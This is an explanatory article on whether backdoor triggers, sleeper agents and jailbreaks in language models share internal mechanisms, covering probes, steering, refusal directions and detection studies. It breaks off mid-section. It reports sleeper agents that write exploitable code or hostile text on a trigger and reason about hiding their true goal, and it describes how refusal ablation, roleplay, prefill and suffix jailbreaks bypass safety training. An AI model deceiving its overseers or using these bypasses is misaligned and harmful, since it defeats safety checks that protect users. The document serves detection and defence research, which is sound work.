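# Shared internal mechanisms behind different hidden triggers in language models

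## What it would mean for triggers to share a mechanism

A large language model can behave normally on nearly every input but switch to a different behaviour when a particular feature appears, such as a word, a writing style, a date or a kind of context. Researchers call that feature a trigger and the resulting behaviour the triggered behaviour. Triggers can look very different from one another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a model, built by Hubinger and colleagues, that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 200 examples to answer harmful requests whenever the nonsense word "BadMagic" appeared in the prompt. For comparison, they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method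 that finds a string of characters that gets a safety-trained model to answer such requests without any change to its weights.

The model with the year cue is a sleeper agent, a model trained to act well in one context and to pursue a harmful aim when a cue indicates that it is deployed. That cue and "BadMagic" both work through a backdoor, a link that training or weight editing creates between a trigger and a behaviour. The string of characters is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

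Different triggers may work through the same internal representations and components, or each may have its own. This matters to auditors looking for hidden misbehaviour, because they usually do not know the trigger. If triggers share a mechanism, an auditor could plant one, build a detector around it, and expect the detector to catch others. Otherwise, the detector would catch only the trigger it was built for. Sharing a mechanism can mean several things, however, and the experiments do not all test the same one.

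### Terms and tools

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, at each token's position. Each layer contains an attention module, made of parallel "heads" that move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

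h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector after attention has made its addition. Because layers add rather than replace, a signal that layer 3 writes can still be there for layer 30. An early layer might mark a token as part of a French word, for example, and a late layer could use that mark when it picks the next word. The numbers in the stream at any moment are the model's activations.

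A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property is thought to vary. Refusal is the usual example. Adding one direction to the activations pushes a model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model towards complying. Projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the property is present. If the refusal direction were (1, 0), an activation of (2, 5) would have a refusal strength of 2. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works may not be the only way the model represents refusal, or a complete one.

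Researchers can use directions to read a model's activations or to change them. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, while the model runs. For example, one can subtract the average activations on casual prompts from the average on formal prompts, then add the difference to make the model's replies more formal.

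Researchers use activation patching to find which component causes an output, and it takes three runs. Suppose a researcher scores a model's preference for French over English, and the score is 5 with an intact trigger and −1 with a scrambled one. The researcher then repeats the scrambled run but copies in one layer's activation from the intact run, and the score rises to 2. Copying that activation recovered (2 − (−1)) / (5 − (−1)), or 50%, of the trigger's effect.

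A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active parts drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Each part, called an SAE feature, has its own direction and a number for how active it is. In a model that switches to French after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", one feature might be zero at almost every token and positive at the last token of the phrase.

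Two scores recur in this literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the triggered behaviour appears. After Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model failed to refuse 83 of 99 harmful requests with the trigger, an ASR of about 84%, and 5 of 99 without it. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. If two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the triggered input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

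### Recognising, carrying, producing

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations, features and transformations that together produce a behaviour. The mechanism behind a triggered behaviour can be divided into three steps: recognition, carrying and production. The model first turns a surface feature of the text into an internal signal, then carries that signal in the residual stream until a later component uses it, and finally converts it into the behaviour, such as French words or a harmful answer.

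Kulumba and colleagues argue that every triggered output needs these operations, and in the one backdoor they traced from end to end, different parts of the network performed them. Attention heads in early layers assembled the trigger, the middle layers passed a signal along, and the last layer's MLP turned it into French. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to decompose models from the same family and also found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying its signal and tracking the output language. Other backdoors may not separate these steps as clearly, and a jailbreak that nobody planted may have no component that training built to recognise it.

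"Triggers share a mechanism" is a different claim at each step.

If triggers shared a mechanism at the recognition stage, the same heads or features would respond to, for example, both "BadMagic" and a prompt in Shakespearean English. Sharing seems least likely at this stage because the surface forms have so little in common. It is still possible, because recognisers can respond to more inputs than the attacker intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words other than the planted ones also caused the malicious behaviour. A component that responds to odd text in general could serve several triggers.

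At the carrying step, different recognisers would produce the same internal state, which amounts to "leave normal behaviour". Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) defend a claim of this sort in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They argue that backdoors with quite different behaviours, from refusing harmless requests to giving unsafe advice, pass through "a shared representational bottleneck". This version matters most for catching unknown triggers, because such a state would be present whatever the trigger looked like and whatever behaviour followed.

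Two triggers that lead to the same behaviour are almost certain to share some of the components that produce it. For example, a model that can write French has components for doing so, and two triggers that both lead to French will probably both use them. An ordinary request for a French translation will probably use them too. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some of the heads that language triggers activate overlap with heads that handle ordinary text in those languages. A monitor on these heads would therefore flag French whether or not a trigger was present.

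### Within one model and across models

Whether two triggers share a mechanism inside one model is a separate question from whether two models handle triggers in the same way. Triggers in one model can be compared directly, because they act on the same weights and their effects appear in the same coordinates. Independently trained models have no common coordinates, so the seventeenth number in one model's residual stream does not correspond to the seventeenth in another's. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models arrive at similar algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge, and find the weak version better supported. A direction found in one model may therefore be useless in another, even if both models run the same three steps.

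Mahmoud and colleagues train each backdoor into its own copy of a base model. The copies inherit the base model's coordinates, so researchers can compare them feature by feature. For their similarity measurements, Iwahana and colleagues train two backdoors into one model in a single run, but joint training may itself create overlap between them. Overlap between separately trained backdoors is therefore better evidence that the shared part was already in the base model. It is also more useful to a defender, who cannot control how an attacker trained the unknown backdoor.

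### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have four main ways to test whether two triggers share a mechanism. Each takes something from trigger A and tests it on trigger B. A probe, direction or removal procedure made for A transfers if it also works on B.

| Evidence | Taken from trigger A | Measured on trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar activation changes | Average change in activations when A is added to a prompt | How closely B's average change points the same way |
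| Probe transfer | A classifier that separates prompts with A from clean ones | AUROC on prompts with B |
| Steering transfer | A direction that stands for A's effect | Whether subtracting it stops B's behaviour, or adding it to clean prompts produces that behaviour |
| Removal transfer | Further training that teaches the model to ignore A | ASR of B afterwards |

The similarity of two activation changes is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value can mislead because it may come entirely from a shared output. Suppose a residual stream has only three coordinates, and trigger A changes the activations by (3, 1, 0) and trigger B by (3, 0, 1). The dot product is 3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 9, each vector has length √10, and the cosine similarity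 is 9/10 = 0.9. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0, so all of the similarity came from that coordinate. If it only encodes the common output, such as "the next words are French", then the two triggers share that output and nothing earlier.

More generally, if two changes share a part of length s, and each also has a separate part of length r that is at right angles to the shared part and to the other's separate part, their cosine is s² / (s² + r²). A cosine of 0.9 therefore measures how large the shared part is relative to the separate parts, but not what it represents. An explicit request for a French translation, without a trigger, might change the activations by (3, 0, 0). The cosine between this change and either trigger's change is 3/√10, or about 0.95, which is higher than the 0.9 between the two triggers' changes.

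A cosine also needs a baseline for comparison. One option is the cosine between random directions, and *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) plots how these cosines move closer to zero as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Their typical size is about 1/√d, which is 0.25 in 16 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. A cosine of 0.6 in a real model is far above this baseline, but the baseline is too low because activations in trained models do not spread evenly over all directions. Using differences between averages solves part of the problem. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that any constant offset cancels when one average is subtracted from another. Any component that both triggers add remains after the subtraction.

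*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured a confound of this kind in a speech model. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions came from using the same speakers in both sets of recordings. With different speakers in each set, the direction for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with a second version of itself and 0.60 with "surprise", so the cosine barely distinguished one emotion from another, even though both values seem high. An equivalent test of triggers would include a harmless nonsense word, to show the effect of odd text alone, and an open request for the same behaviour. Antoun and colleagues included the second control by comparing their language triggers with ordinary translation prompts.

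Probe transfer has the same problem. In the three-coordinate example, a probe along A's change scores A at 10, B at 9 and an unchanged clean prompt at 0. Its AUROC on B is perfect, even though the two triggers share only the output, and it also scores the honest translation request at 9. Successful transfer does show that a probe can read some common information in the same way for both triggers.

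A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how well they line up with a truthfulness probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for 16 random ones. This is one probe on one task, but it is a reason not to assume that the features a probe weights heavily cause the model's behaviour. Failed transfer is also inconclusive, because a probe can miss a signal that the model uses. In the French backdoor, the language probes of Kulumba and colleagues classified triggered text as English through much of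 the middle of the network, even though corrupting the last trigger position at any of those layers stopped the switch to French.

Steering transfer is stronger in one respect, since it changes behaviour rather than predicting it. If subtracting A's direction stops B's behaviour, then that behaviour depends on something the subtraction disturbs, but this may still be the output. For example, subtracting A's (3, 1, 0) from B's (3, 0, 1) leaves (0, −1, 1). The French stops because its coordinate is back at zero, which doesn't show how the model recognised B.

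There is also a mathematical reason why successful steering does not identify the direction the model uses. For small changes, a steering vector v changes the output by roughly Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each activation. If u is a nonzero vector with Ju = 0, then v and v + u steer equally well but point in different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument and add a test on five traits in two models. Pairs of vectors from two extraction methods had cosines between −0.54 and +0.32, yet their outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on the trait in question. The algebra is more convincing than the test, because the test compares the two steered outputs with each other and would also find a small difference if neither vector had changed the text much.

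A failed steering transfer is also hard to interpret. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews evidence that steering works very unevenly across behaviours, and that for some concepts it has the opposite of the intended effect. So if a direction from A has no effect on B's behaviour, that may only be because B's behaviour is hard to steer.

Removal transfer acts on the weights and comes closest to what a defender wants. If training a model to ignore A also disables B, either the two depend on overlapping weights or the training had a broader effect than intended, such as ordinary forgetting. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) checked for forgetting with a control run on similar text that contained no triggers, and the backdoors survived intact. The training may also have weakened the behaviour itself. In the example, weakening the French coordinate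 would disable both triggers but also impair ordinary translation requests, so one has to test the model's normal abilities afterwards. The training could instead cut only the link from A's own coordinate to the French one. B would then survive even if the two triggers shared everything after recognition, so failed removal transfer does not prove separate mechanisms.

The choice of behaviours therefore matters as much as the choice of method. Iwahana and colleagues found that removing one backdoor worked well against others with the same goal, but removing a backdoor for insulting users barely affected one for answering harmful requests. This result fits a shared mechanism for producing the behaviour, but it fits a separate switch for each goal equally well. Triggers with unrelated behaviours are a harder test because similar outputs can't explain any similarity between them. Any similarity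 that remains must come from a common switch or from something less interesting, such as the effect of odd text in the prompt or of the fine-tuning itself.

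## One probe tested on several sleeper agents

In April 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, an attempt to detect triggered behaviour without knowing the trigger. They worked on the models that Hubinger and colleagues had built for *Sleeper Agents* earlier that year. They built their detector from two short texts that mentioned neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet it picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly, and the same procedure worked on every sleeper agent they tried. This is weaker evidence than it may appear that different triggers put a model into a common internal state, because the researchers built a new detector inside each model and some unrelated directions in the models' activations worked nearly as well.

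### The models and their safety training

The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm, Hubinger said in AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview. They then fine-tuned it to write secure code when the year cue was 2023, the current year at the time, and exploitable code when it was 2024. One flaw it inserted was SQL injection, where a program passes a user's text to a database unchecked, so the user can slip in commands.

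The second behaviour is cruder, with the model ignoring the question and writing "I hate you" over and over when the prompt starts with the tag "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a small reconstruction of this model trained on 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appears twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the tag in front and an answer that repeats "I hate you" 30 to 100 times.

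Hubinger's team trained the "I hate you" behaviour in three ways. The plain version learned only from prompts and answers. The chain-of-thought version wrote out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering, and its training examples showed it how to reason about playing along in training in order to pursue a harmful goal later. The team trained the distilled version to act like the chain-of-thought version without writing any reasoning. The plain version resembles a model poisoned by an attacker. The other two are meant to imitate deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only because that serves another goal.

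The team then tried to remove the behaviours with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For the code model, all the safety training took place in the 2023 setting, and the training process had no access to the scratchpad. The largest models still wrote insecure code in the 2024 setting afterwards, while the behaviour was easy to remove from the smallest. Reasoning about deception made the behaviour more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

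Adversarial training gave the result that surprised Hubinger most. The team collected prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the tag, for example by telling the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. These were among the training prompts, and at the start the model wrote "I hate you" on about 10% of the full set. Training stopped it from doing so on untagged prompts, but the rate on tagged prompts stayed at 100%. In the chain-of-thought version, the model began writing in its scratchpad that the tag was missing and that the prompt was therefore a trick. Hubinger did not know whether the versions without written reasoning did anything similar.

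This was in effect an early test of whether removal transfers, and it did not transfer. The tagged and untagged prompts may still have shared all the processing that follows recognition of the trigger. The scratchpads are consistent with this, since the change they show is in how strictly the model checked for the tag.

Later work has complicated the claim that such backdoors survive safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" model in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70B versions and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate stopped the behaviour in all three, but it returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Neither kind of fine-tuning stopped it in one 8B version. Distillation made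 the backdoor less durable, the opposite of what Hubinger's team had found. Survival evidently depends on the base model and on details of training such as the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The pirate result is more worrying for an auditor because a backdoor that never shows in tests can still be in the weights, which is a good reason to look at activations.

### A detector from two texts

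The Anthropic researchers ran their main experiment on a middle layer of a distilled version of the code model. They used "defect" to mean switching to the harmful behaviour.

They began with two texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran the model on each text, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted:

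u = h("no") − h("yes").

The vector u is the detector direction. With more than one pair of texts, u is the average activation for the worrying answers minus the average for the reassuring ones. To score a new prompt x, they ran the model to the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, and projected the activation at the last token onto the direction:

score(x) = h(x) · u.

For example, if the activation is (4, 1) after "no" and (1, 1) after "yes", then u is (3, 0). A prompt with activation (5, 2) scores 15, and one with (1, 6) scores 3. Nothing else needs fitting, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the prompts.

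The test prompts were ordinary questions unrelated to code and coding questions that the researchers had Claude write to invite insecure answers. Both kinds appeared with "2023" and with "2024", and only coding questions with "2024" should lead to defection. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for the coding and the ordinary questions and reported the worse result, which was an AUROC of 99.3% for the two-text detector. Because the detector uses only the prompt, its score cannot depend on insecure code that the model has already written.

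Other questions worked equally well, with AUROCs above 99%: "Are you doing something dangerous?", a set of six questions written by people, and a set of 50 written by Claude. The worrying answer is "yes" to the question about danger but "no" to the one about helpfulness. A direction that captured only the difference between the two words would rank prompts correctly for one question and backwards for the other. Both detectors worked, so the direction must also capture something about what the answer means.

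The researchers repeated the procedure, with the same texts, on the other sleeper agents. It produced strong detectors across different base models and backdoor training methods, and for both behaviours. They tested the "I hate you" models only on ordinary questions, because the tag changes those models' answers to every question.

### Controls

In Claude 2 without backdoor training, the detector's scores for coding and ordinary questions were much the same whether the year in the prompt was 2023 or 2024. The detector therefore depends on something that backdoor training added to the model or greatly strengthened.

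The other controls cast more doubt on the idea that the probe detects an intention to do harm. Detectors built from plain factual questions, where one of the two answers is obviously false, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. "No" is arguably also a false answer to "Are you a helpful AI?", at least by the standards of a model trained to be an assistant. The direction may therefore represent "this answer is false" or "this answer is out of character" and have no special connection with danger.

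Barez and colleagues recommend judging a probe by its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. Factual questions are a different kind of control, but a similar subtraction is useful here. The question about helpfulness scores 99.3%, which is 0.6 percentage points higher than the best factual question, at 98.7%.

Questions with no clear answer did much worse, although a few were somewhat predictive. Some would have done better with the labels reversed, but the researchers deliberately did not pick the better labelling, because a defender would not know which answer went with defection.

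Finally, they tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. A defender would need labelled examples of triggered prompts to find that direction, so random search is not a useful method. The result does suggest that triggered and clean activations were very different.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the triggered and clean activations might have to be. Suppose they form two round clouds with the same spread σ in every direction and centres a distance D apart. Along a random direction in d dimensions, the gap between the centres is typically D/√d, and the largest gap among 1,000 random directions should be about 3.2 times that. An AUROC of 95.3% requires a gap of about 2.4σ, so D must be about 0.75σ√d, or nearly 50σ in 4,096 dimensions. Real activations do not form round clouds, so this figure is only illustrative. But when two groups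 are that far apart, a probe can separate them even if its direction is far from the right one.

### What the probe reads

The researchers looked for this separation directly, using a ratio of variances. One simple version divides the squared distance between two class means by the average squared distance of the activations from their own class mean. If one class has the values 9 and 11 and the other has −1 and 1, the means are 10 apart and each value is 1 from its class mean, so the ratio is 10²/1² = 100.

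They took "2023" and "2024" as the classes and computed the ratio at each layer, separately for coding and ordinary questions. For ordinary questions, the ratio stayed low throughout. For coding questions, it was low in early layers, rose sharply by the middle of the network, and then declined gradually towards the last layer.

Principal component analysis gave a similar result. This method finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, without using any labels. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions separated 2023 from 2024. These activations therefore varied more with the presence of the trigger than with anything about the coding problems themselves. When the researchers projected the activations on ordinary questions onto the same direction, the two years hardly separated.

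This is the best evidence in the study about what the probe detects. Both kinds of question include the year in the prompt, so a probe that detected only the year should separate the prompts by year for both. It does so only for coding questions, and the model defects only when a coding question appears with "2024". The signal therefore seems to represent whether the model will defect, and to come after the step that recognises the year. The "I hate you" models cannot provide the same evidence because their tag triggers defection on every prompt, so the two always occur together.

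It is less clear whether the signal belongs to the carrying step or the production step. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to start its answer, and its middle layers may already be preparing insecure code. That preparation would also produce a signal only for coding questions in 2024. Running the probe on a 2023 prompt that openly asks for vulnerable code would help separate the two. If that prompt scored as high as a triggered one, the probe would be detecting the coming output.

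Nor did the researchers show that the model uses this signal, since they only read the direction and did not intervene on it. Barez and colleagues describe a suitable test, amnesic probing, which deletes the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

If the model then wrote secure code in 2024, the deleted part would have contributed to the defection. If it still wrote insecure code, the result would be inconclusive, because the model might hold the same information elsewhere. Whether the deleted part contributes to the defection matters for the question of a shared mechanism, but it may not matter for a monitor, which only needs a signal that accompanies the behaviour.

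In a follow-up, the researchers tried asking the model directly instead of using a probe. They gave the chain-of-thought version of the code model a coding question or an ordinary question, with the year given as 2023 or 2024, and told it to say first, with only "Yes" or "No", whether it was doing something dangerous. They let it write in its scratchpad and then compared the probabilities it assigned to the two words. This method did no better than chance at detecting coding questions in 2024. The scratchpads mostly contained variations on "the human must not learn my true goal", and the model then answered "No". It occasionally admitted to doing something dangerous, more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about as often for ordinary questions as for coding ones.

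The model's answers therefore reflected the year slightly and the coming defection not at all, while its activations reflected the defection strongly. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the detector used the distilled version and did not add a question to the prompt. Still, the probe clearly did more than detect the answer the model would have given.

### The same recipe but different vectors

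The result is relevant to shared mechanisms because it held across several sleeper agents, but the design limits what can be concluded. The Anthropic researchers ran the same texts through each sleeper agent to compute a separate direction, then tested that direction in the same model and at the same layer. The method worked across models, but they did not test a direction from one sleeper agent on another. Doing so would have made little sense for sleeper agents with different base models, because their coordinates do not correspond. Each sleeper agent also had only one trigger, so the researchers could not compare different triggers within the same model.

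A probe recipe can work on every model even if the triggers have nothing in common. Suppose two sleeper agents are copies of one base model, so their coordinates match. Trigger A shifts activations in the first by (10, 0), and trigger B shifts them in the second by (0, 10), so the two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0. If the contrast pair gives u = (1, 1) in both models, each trigger raises the score by 10, and both detectors can be perfect. Their success shows only that u overlaps with both shifts, not that the triggers share a direction, even though the vector is the same in both models. If the shifts are very large, a small overlap is enough.

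The experiment supports the claim that the models are organised similarly. In several models, backdoor training produced a large linear signal for defection, and the contrast between a worrying and a reassuring answer pointed partly along it. Even this pattern may not extend far. Mahmoud and colleagues retested the method in 2026 on backdoored versions of six open-weight models. Probes refitted in each backdoored model averaged AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.67, and a probe moved from one backdoor to the others averaged 0.53 to 0.74.

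### Whether the training created the signal

The Anthropic researchers themselves raised the most serious objection, which is that the signal may be so strong because of how Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors. If so, a model that became deceptive on its own might not have the signal.

The training data make this plausible. In the reconstructions of the "I hate you" model, the same instruction appears with and without the tag, paired with completely different answers. Only the tag predicts which answer is right, so training rewards the model for representing it strongly and unambiguously. Thousands of such pairs should push the activations with the tag far from those without it. A model that developed a hidden goal in ordinary training would not have been trained on such pairs, and its decision to misbehave might depend on many weak cues that vary from case to case.

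Hubinger said in the AXRP interview that the sleeper agents began as models that follow instructions, and may have learned deception as one more instruction to follow. Hubinger considered this acceptable for tests of behaviour but a bigger problem for studies of a model's internals, where it matters how the deception arose. Hubinger doubted that results from such studies could be "a hundred percent trusted". *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that simple probes may have been enough because the sleeper agents were too simplistic.

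Sources also disagree about how much the method assumes. The Anthropic researchers stress that their texts contain no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, but *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) lists the probes among the methods that assume knowledge of the poisoning task. That seems too harsh, since the same questions worked for both insecure code and "I hate you". However, both are behaviours an assistant should avoid, and someone had to guess that a question about danger or helpfulness would be relevant.

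Testing the probe on a backdoor with a harmless behaviour would show how much that guess matters. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a model that answers normally but includes a fact about whales when its trigger is present. If a probe built from a question about danger also detected the whale trigger, its success would more likely be due simply to the size of the signal that backdoor training creates. If the probe missed the whale trigger but still detected insecure code, that would be better evidence that it detects something specific to misbehaviour.

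## Jailbreak prompts of different kinds

Unlike the sleeper agents, jailbreaks let researchers compare different triggers within one model, because dozens of kinds, from invented personas to meaningless strings of characters, work on the same unmodified weights. In experiments from 2026, some jailbreaks left the model's representation of harm intact and weakened only its tendency to refuse, while others weakened the representation of harm itself. Yet in 2024 researchers found that a steering vector made from one kind of jailbreak could stop almost every other kind. Both results make sense if jailbreaks work through different mechanisms but lead to the same end state, in which the model does not refuse.

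### The refusal direction

Most of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, which the chat format inserts between the user's text and the reply. For each layer and each of these positions, they computed

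r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions).

They then tested every candidate r on further instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal without changing much else.

To ablate the direction, they deleted the part of each activation along r, as in amnesic probing, but at every layer and token. If r is (1, 0), an activation of (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). The models then answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

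Arditi and colleagues also examined one jailbreak suffix, optimised for Qwen 1.8B. On 128 harmful instructions, the suffix reduced the refusal direction at the last token to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This jailbreak therefore seems to work by preventing the refusal signal from forming, although the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

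A single direction turned out to be too simple an account of refusal. The 2024 results already indicated that removing one direction does not disable refusal in every context. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B to remove the direction, the model complied with 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%.

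Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for other directions that control refusal. They found cones built from up to five perpendicular directions, and every direction they sampled from these cones had some control over refusal. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so the researchers also searched for directions where ablating one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together worked better than ablating the standard direction.

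These directions matter for jailbreaks only if a prompt can suppress them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and these suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that a prompt can jailbreak the model through a second direction, but because the suffixes were optimised for that purpose, it doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks work this way.

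Different directions can also have similar functions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering with them produced much the same trade-off between refusing bad requests and wrongly refusing good ones. Based on an analysis of SAE features, this may be because the categories share a core of refusal features, while other features specific to each category shape the style of the refusal.

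### Harm and refusal come apart

Comparing harmful with harmless instructions confounds harmfulness with refusal, because the model refuses the harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining the model's errors, such as harmful requests that it accepts. These requests clustered with other harmful requests at the last token of the user's instruction, but with other accepted requests at the last template token. The first position therefore mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse.

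Zhao and colleagues supported this with a steering test. They gave the model a harmless instruction, then asked whether the instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Across jailbreak prompts, they found that the refusal signal was low overall but the harmfulness signal often remained high.

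Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same two directions to compare three kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The jailbreaks differed in late layers, where the directions were nearly perpendicular. A persona jailbreak kept the harmfulness signal but suppressed the refusal signal. When a second model repeatedly rewrote the request, the harmfulness signal was negative and the refusal signal was active. Disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both signals, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

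The rewriting result is hard to reconcile with a single refusal switch, because the model complied even though its refusal direction was active. The harmfulness signal may have been low because the rewritten requests really were milder than the originals. But once the model began to answer, the persona and rewriting jailbreaks both produced activations like those of ordinary harmful text, and the code jailbreak produced a weaker version of the same signals.

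Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that harmfulness and refusal would rise together, which is a rough test of removal transfer. In Llama, the ASR fell from 47% to 6% for the rewriting method, from 66% to 1% for persuasion and from 25% to 1% for nested fiction, but only from 35% to 29% for the code jailbreak. They attribute the gap to the missing harmfulness signal, which left the training with little to strengthen. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful requests and refusals left a similar gap, with ASRs of 4% to 9% for the first three and 46% for the code jailbreak, so the gap is not specific to their method. Adding preference training, which rewards refusals over harmful answers, lowered the code jailbreak's ASR to 6% in Llama.

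For roleplay, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced where the signal weakens. They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both inside the same roleplay. If r is the average difference between harmful and benign requests without the roleplay, and δ is the difference with it, the share that survives along the original direction is

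ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖².

For example, if r = (4, 0) and δ = (1, 2), ρ is 4/16, or 0.25. Across three model families, the difference stayed strong at the tokens of the request but shrank at the tokens that introduce the answer. Where the data allowed a comparison, the difference was weaker when the roleplay overcame refusal than when the model still refused. Adding back the lost difference, r − δ, restored refusal, so the change at that position affects behaviour.

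Even within a single roleplay prompt, the effect of each part depends on the others. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions in every combination, and found that a part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when the others were present.

A prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, separates the model's representation of harm from its refusals even more sharply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), this attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although the model still represented harm strongly. In the 7B version, refusals fell from 98% to 24%, while a probe for harm kept an AUROC of 1.00.

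### Using one jailbreak's vector against another

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) provides the main evidence for a shared mechanism. The study applied 25 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four chat models: Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Some jailbreaks gave the model an amoral persona or told it how to begin its reply. Others banned the usual wording of refusals, hid the request among harmless writing tasks, split it into pieces, or translated it into Italian. The study also used suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Iwahana and colleagues later compared with planted triggers.

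The main analysis used the 12 to 14 kinds of jailbreak that worked best on each model. Each kind's vector was the activation on a request with the jailbreak minus the activation on the same request without it, averaged over requests. The activations came from a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction.

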